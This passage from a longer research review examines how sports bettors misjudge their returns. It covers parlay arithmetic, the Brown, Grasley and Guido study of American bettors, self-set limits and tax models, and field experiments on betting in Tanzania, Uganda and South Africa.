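Sportsbooks also treat winners and losers differently. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) describes companies that offer extravagant perks to customers who lose large sums, and raises questions about how they treat their biggest winners. If a customer loses $2,000 and returns the next day to use a free bet, this may look like loss chasing in the records. A winner limited to $5 bets will seem to have become cautious. To separate the customer's reaction from the company's, researchers need to know who received offers and who faced limits.

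Researchers can use luck to test whether losing makes people bet more. Suppose two people with similar betting histories stake the same amount on opposite teams in an even match, and a goal in the last minute decides which of them loses. If the losers of such bets consistently bet more the next day than the winners, and betting companies treated both groups alike, the loss is probably the cause.

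Someone who bets again after losing might want to get even, might think a win is due after a run of bad luck, or might have enjoyed the match and have free time on Sunday. Records can sometimes help distinguish these reasons. Someone betting to get even has more reason to stop on returning to zero than someone betting for enjoyment. If unusually many betting sessions ended just after the customer recovered an earlier loss, that would suggest loss chasing. It would not show whether the customers thought the odds were in their favour.

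## What bettors expect, and trials that try to correct them

Betting records show what people staked and lost, but not what they expected. To learn that, researchers have to ask bettors for a forecast, which they can then compare with the same bettors' results. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) did this with frequent American sports bettors in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, the study behind Stanford's policy brief.

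### Forecasts and results

Brown and colleagues advertised on social media for people who bet on sports at least once a week and had staked at least $100 in the past month. Participants linked their sportsbook accounts to the study, which let the researchers see almost every bet they placed between January and June 2024. Participants also answered three surveys, a month apart. The final sample was 444 people. Before the surveys began, the typical participant staked $153 a week, and more than a quarter staked over $1,000.

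In the surveys, participants forecast how much they would gain or lose for every $100 they staked over the next 30 days. On average, they expected to roughly break even but lost $7.50. Paying some of them for accurate forecasts made no difference, so people were probably not just boasting.

Someone who expected to break even but lost $10 per $100 may simply have had bad luck that month. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each person's error came from luck or careless answers and adjusted for it. After this adjustment, 10% of participants overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar, while 9% underestimated them. Less educated people tended to be more overoptimistic, and the heaviest bettors less.

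The sample probably understates the problem. Of 2,062 people who agreed to take part, only 555 linked all their accounts. Those who completed the study were 96% male, and 82% had a degree. They also scored higher on questions about how gambling works than the weekly sports bettors in a national survey did.

Unlike these overoptimistic sports bettors, lottery players tended to underestimate how much lotteries pay back. Sports bettors choose their bets and follow commentators who argue about which team will win, so they have more reason to think they can beat the odds.

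### How parlays multiply a mistake

The share of money people staked on parlays best predicted overoptimism. People who bet heavily on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who bet little on them. Their results were far worse than other people's, but their forecasts were not much lower.

A parlay combines several bets, called legs, and the payout from each leg becomes the stake on the next, so the bookmaker's edge compounds. An even-chance bet against the point spread returns 95.5 cents per dollar on average, so a parlay of five such bets returns 0.955^5 dollars, or about 79 cents.

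The table assumes that the legs are independent and that the sportsbook gives the same odds on each leg as on a single bet. Payouts include the stake.

| Legs | Payout on a winning $1 ticket | Average return if right 50% of the time | Average return if right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.91 | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| 2 | $3.64 | $0.91 | $1.10 |
| 3 | $6.96 | $0.87 | $1.16 |
| 5 | $25.36 | $0.79 | $1.28 |

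A parlay compounds bettors' mistakes about their own skill as well as the bookmaker's edge. Someone who picks winners 50% of the time but thinks it is 55% overestimates the return on a single bet by about 10 cents per dollar and the return on a five-leg parlay by 48 cents. If the same person thinks they are right 52.4% of the time, just enough to break even, they will expect to break even on both kinds of bet but lose an average of about 5 cents per dollar on the single bet and 21 cents on the parlay.

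Sportsbook revenue fits this arithmetic. According to Stanford, parlays bring in 60% to 75% of revenue from 25% to 35% of the money staked in the few states that report them separately. Near the middle of those ranges, sportsbooks keep almost five times as much of each dollar bet on parlays as of each dollar bet on anything else.

Brown and colleagues found that parlay bettors were more overoptimistic than people who bet at similar odds without parlays. Long odds made no difference on their own, so an attraction to long shots is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers could not tell whether parlays mislead people or attract people who are already overoptimistic.

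### Accurate memories and hopeful forecasts

Some economists have proposed that people stay confident by forgetting their losses. If so, showing them their results should make them more realistic. Sportsbooks offer tools based on this idea. DraftKings, for example, gives customers a summary of their wins and losses, and Australia requires sportsbooks to email every customer a monthly statement.

Brown and colleagues tested this by asking participants how much they had won or lost per $100 since January. They then showed a random half of the participants the true figure next to their answer and invited them to revise their forecast for the next month.

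On average, participants remembered their past returns as, if anything, slightly worse than they were. They were overoptimistic only about the future, so learning their true past returns was not bad news for most of them and did not lower their forecasts on average. People reacted only weakly to surprises. Someone who learned that they had done 10 cents per dollar worse than they thought lowered their forecast by about 1 cent. The most overoptimistic people did not lower their forecasts any more than others did, because they did not remember their past returns any more favorably.

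Bettors have some reason to give their own past results little weight. Suppose someone places 17 equal bets a week, each returning $4.60 per dollar staked if it wins (roughly typical of the sample), and loses 7.5 cents per dollar on average. After 14 weeks, luck will typically move the result by about 12 cents per dollar in either direction, and the bettor will have about a one in four chance of being ahead. The same kind of noise slowed learning in the laboratory versions of the company problem. But luck can't explain why the errors were mostly in one direction. A bettor who gives little weight to their own record should expect to lose about as much as other people do, which was about 9% of stakes at American sportsbooks in 2023.

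People may instead remember losses and explain them away. In 1983, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked people who bet on American football to record their thoughts about the results. They spent more time on their losses than on their wins. They tended to put losses down to flukes, such as a single unlucky play, but took wins at face value. Weeks later, they remembered their losses better. Someone who thinks this way can know exactly how much they have lost and still expect to do better next month.

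The two studies are consistent, but Brown and colleagues did not ask bettors why they had lost, so they can't confirm that this was the cause. Their trial also showed people their record only once. A monthly statement might work better if it also included the customer's earlier forecasts, because the error is in the forecasts.

### What people would pay to bet less

Some bettors may know the cost and still bet more than they want to. Brown and colleagues measured this with a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid participants $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily betting over 30 days. A cut of $10 a day adds up to $300 over the month, so the bonus paid 2 cents for each dollar not bet.

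The bonus works like a fixed payment, averaging $27.75, minus 2 cents for every dollar people bet. The researchers estimated that this deduction cost participants $12.03 on average, counting both the bets they would still make and those they would give up. Someone who was happy with how much they bet should therefore have valued the offer at $15.72.

The researchers measured how much bettors valued the bonus by having them choose between it and a series of fixed sums. Bettors valued it at $17.58 on average, $1.86 more than expected. The extra money is what they would pay for a push to bet less. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274, so they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents for each dollar they avoided betting, about a tenth of the error in their forecasts.

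Participants bet slightly less than they predicted, which suggests that they did not underestimate how tempted they would be. This seems to conflict with the experiments on loss chasing, in which people broke their own plans. But both can be true, since a bettor can chase losses on a bad Sunday and still know roughly how much they usually bet in a month.

Self-control problems may be more common or more serious among bettors in general than the small average suggests. A fifth of participants said they bet too much, although only 2% said they bet because they couldn't stop. People with serious gambling problems may be less willing to share their accounts with researchers. The sample averaged 2.9 on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems, compared with 6.8 for weekly sports bettors in the national survey. Brown and colleagues say their study was not designed to examine severe problem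 gambling.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Most American states with legal sports betting require sportsbooks to let customers limit their own betting, but few customers do. In the sample, 93% of people had heard of limits and 7% had used them, and DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that fewer than 5% of its customers in the state used them.

Customers may never get around to setting a limit, so Brown and colleagues required half of the participants to enter a weekly limit in each of their betting apps. Anyone who didn't want one could enter $9,999,999. The researchers gave video instructions and reminded people how much they had said they would ideally bet.

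The limits participants chose would have reduced betting by only 3% on average. They wanted to bet 7.7% less, according to an estimate based on how they valued the bonus, and their stated ideals implied a larger cut. The limits were well targeted, since people with no sign of a self-control problem almost never chose one that would restrict them. But many who wanted to bet less left themselves free to bet as before, often because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

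Stanford's brief calls both limits and records of past results "largely ineffective". On limits, the brief is harsher than the paper, which describes them as a partial solution. Unlike the limits that students broke in the dollar auction, a sportsbook limit stays in place for a cooling-off period after a customer tries to remove it.

### How much less people would bet if they knew the price

Brown and colleagues also asked participants how they would respond if every sportsbook made its odds 2% worse. The average answer implied a cut in betting about half as large as the 34% cut the bonus had produced. The researchers thought these answers were a better guide to the effect of price, because the name "Bet Less Bonus" may have encouraged people to bet less regardless of the money.

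They used the answers to estimate the effects of a tax on stakes that would make bettors face the costs they overlook. Existing taxes on stakes averaged about 2 cents per dollar in 2023. In their model, if everyone made the same average mistake, the ideal tax would be about 9 cents and would cut betting by 53%. But the heaviest bettors make smaller mistakes than others, so the researchers prefer a version of the model that allows for these differences. In that version, the best single tax rate is about 5 cents, which would cut betting by about 30%.

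These figures estimate how much betting by frequent bettors depends on mistakes. They are based on hypothetical answers, and any mistake the study did not measure appears in them as genuine preference. Still, they suggest that much of the betting would continue at the true price. Participants also named the payment they would need to stop betting for 30 days. On average, this payment was larger than the hidden cost of their overoptimism, so by this measure a ban would leave them worse off.

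### The same odds with and without football

*The Magic of the Game* (Chegere, Falco and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested whether football itself makes people expect too much. The researchers recruited 729 regular bettors outside betting shops in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. Their 2022 working paper, *It's a Sure Win!*, gives the details.

Each person received 10,000 shillings, about $4.30 or a day's pay, and had to bet all of it. The researchers randomly assigned some people to bet on an English Premier League match that evening and others to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of 100. They based the number of balls of each colour and the prizes on bookmakers' odds for the match, so both groups faced the same gamble.

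People betting on football put their chance of winning 14 to 16 percentage points higher than people betting on the balls. On a simpler question about how likely people were to win, the gap was about 7 points. The football bettors also wanted 1,700 to 2,800 shillings more to sell their bet before the result. But they did no better, losing an average of 588 shillings compared with 504 for the ball bettors.

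Chegere and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence in predicting matches. That view is complicated by the fact that participants who were given a ready-made bet on the favourite, instead of choosing for themselves, overestimated their chances almost as much. The researchers reply that most people would have picked the favourite anyway. They also found that on days when more people disagreed with the ready-made bet, those who could choose valued their bets more highly relative to those who could not, but that difference could have been due to chance, and there were only seven matches. The published version replaced "overconfidence" in the subtitle with "sports betting behavior".

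Participants may also have misunderstood the odds, since bookmakers state them as payouts and bettors may not convert these into probabilities. Chegere and colleagues therefore showed half of the football bettors the probability of each result. This had almost no effect on their expectations or the value they put on the bet. Knowing what the odds imply doesn't help much if a bettor thinks the bookmaker is wrong about the match.

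### Betting for a sum that is hard to save

Herskowitz (2021), in *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs*, studied 1,708 men in Kampala, Uganda, who bet regularly, were self-employed and earned less than $50 a week. Of these men, 79% said they bet mainly to get money, and 15% said they bet mainly for fun.

The typical bet was a parlay in which a man paid 35 cents to predict seven or eight matches, with about a 0.35% chance of winning $55. The ticket returned 19 cents on average, a house edge of 45%, which compounds from about 8% per match.

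No one would choose these terms as an investment, but in Friedman and Savage's model, someone might still accept them if they need a large sum and have no good way to get it. People in Kampala wanted to buy things such as motorcycles, tools and furniture. Moneylenders charged about 50% interest on a six-month loan. Saving was also hard, because 55% of the men feared theft at home and about 30% felt pressure to spend.

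Suppose a man spends $2.19 a week on tickets, the median in the study, and wants $55. If he saved the money instead, he would have $55 in 25 weeks. If he bought typical tickets, he would wait 46 weeks on average for a win, with a 37% chance of still having won nothing by then. Saving would also take about 46 weeks if he lost 45% of what he put aside to relatives, thieves and temptation, and betting becomes a reasonable choice only if his losses are about that large.

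Herskowitz tested the idea by making saving easier. He gave a randomly chosen group wooden boxes, nailed shut with a slot for money, and helped them write a savings target on the outside. A month later, their demand for betting was 0.18 standard deviations lower than the others', a fairly small effect. The measure of demand included what they said they spent on betting and a choice between betting tickets and cash. Herskowitz had already filled in the tickets and hidden the predictions, so choosing them offered little fun.

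Two further experiments used the same choice. Men who had just answered questions about something they wanted to buy were 16% more likely to take the maximum number of tickets. Others first worked through a weekly budget, and those who found they could save more than they had thought were 44% less likely to do so. If betting were only entertainment, finding they had money to spare should have made them want to bet more.

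These results weaken the assumption that people who repeatedly accept bad odds must be making a mistake. Someone can know that a ticket loses money on average and still have a reason to buy it. An earlier version of the paper, *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Expenditures* (2016), includes rough calculations suggesting that betting may be rational for people who find it very hard to save. But Herskowitz did not show that the men knew their chances. The Tanzanian bettors overestimated their chances of winning, and 88% of them gave money as a reason for betting, so people can bet out of need and still be overconfident.

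The need for a lump sum also explains the American results poorly. The participants had average household incomes of $156,000, and 81% said betting made games more fun to watch.

### Rolling dice to feel the odds

Britain, France and Italy require lottery operators to tell buyers the chances of winning. Such information has had little effect in trials. Chegere and colleagues cite an experiment in Thailand in which telling households the odds of the government lottery did not reduce what they would pay for a ticket. School and university courses on gambling often correct misconceptions without reducing gambling.

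Abel, Cole and Zia (2021), in *Changing Gambling Behavior through Experiential Learning*, tried to teach the odds through experience to people in South Africa. Most of the 841 participants were women in savings and borrowing groups. A randomly chosen half rolled a die until it showed a six, and then rolled two dice until both showed sixes. The surveyors then told them that winning the lottery jackpot was even less likely than rolling nine sixes at once. The other half had a lesson about credit.

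On average, the dice game had no effect on gambling. But it seemed to make some people gamble more and others less, depending on how long they took to roll two sixes. Right after the lesson, everyone could pay 1 rand to draw a ball from a bag in which one ball in ten paid 5 rand, a house edge of 50%. A year later, the researchers asked whether people had played the lottery in the past six months.

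| Group | Average number of draws bought | Played the lottery, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on credit | 0.78 | 7.4% |
| Dice, two sixes quickly | 1.00 | 10.7% |
| Dice, many rolls needed | 0.63 | 4.7% |

People who quickly rolled two sixes seem to have learned that unlikely things happen, while the others seem to have learned that unlikely things don't happen. Hertwig's subjects, who sampled gambles for themselves, also relied on the small samples they happened to draw. People can therefore learn the wrong lesson from hands-on experience as easily as the right one.

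The year-later figures come from only 585 people, partly because some of the devices lost their data, and few of those people played the lottery at all. The difference between the two dice groups was barely statistically significant, and neither group differed clearly from the people who had the credit lesson.

The number of rolls also depended on the surveyors as well as luck. To avoid tiring people, surveyors were supposed to stop after 25 unsuccessful rolls, but some stopped sooner. Half of the participants had finished by the twelfth roll, though only 29% would be expected to have rolled two sixes by then. Abel and colleagues found that the pattern held when they left out the surveyors who tended to stop early. They suggest having people roll more often, or roll nine dice at once, so that luck matters less.

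Those who needed many rolls also bought more scratch cards. This suggests that they had learned something about the lottery but had not lost interest in gambling. A regulator who counted only lottery tickets would overestimate the benefit.

### What players say about themselves

Surveys without linked accounts rely on what players report. In a September 2026 Scripps survey, 79% of prediction-market users said they had lost money. Pew found that 56% of Polymarket accounts were losing money over six weeks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. They cover different people and periods, and some users who said they had lost money may be ahead overall.

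The Tanzanian bettors reported implausibly good results. Their average reported gain over the previous two weeks was about 40,000 shillings, even without the largest reported win, though half said they had lost money overall. A few big wins could produce that average, but in such a large group betting against a bookmaker's edge, it is more likely that some people exaggerated their wins or forgot their losses. Chegere and colleagues suspect selective memory.

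This seems to contradict the accurate memories in the American study, but the Americans bet mostly through apps that record every bet, and the researchers paid them for accurate recall, which they knew could be checked. The Tanzanians bought tickets in shops and had no such reason to be careful. A study of Kenyans who bet by mobile phone found that they adjusted their betting about as much after bad results as after good ones, which also counts against the idea that bettors ignore their losses.

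What people say about their betting depends on how researchers ask. Herskowitz asked for the main reason people bet, while Brown and colleagues let people choose several, so the 39% of Americans who said they won money on average could also say that betting made games more fun. Of the Tanzanians, 57% said they sometimes bet more than they should, while 20% of the Americans said they bet too much in a typical week. The American question is stricter, so the gap does not show that overbetting is nearly three times as common in Dar es Salaam.
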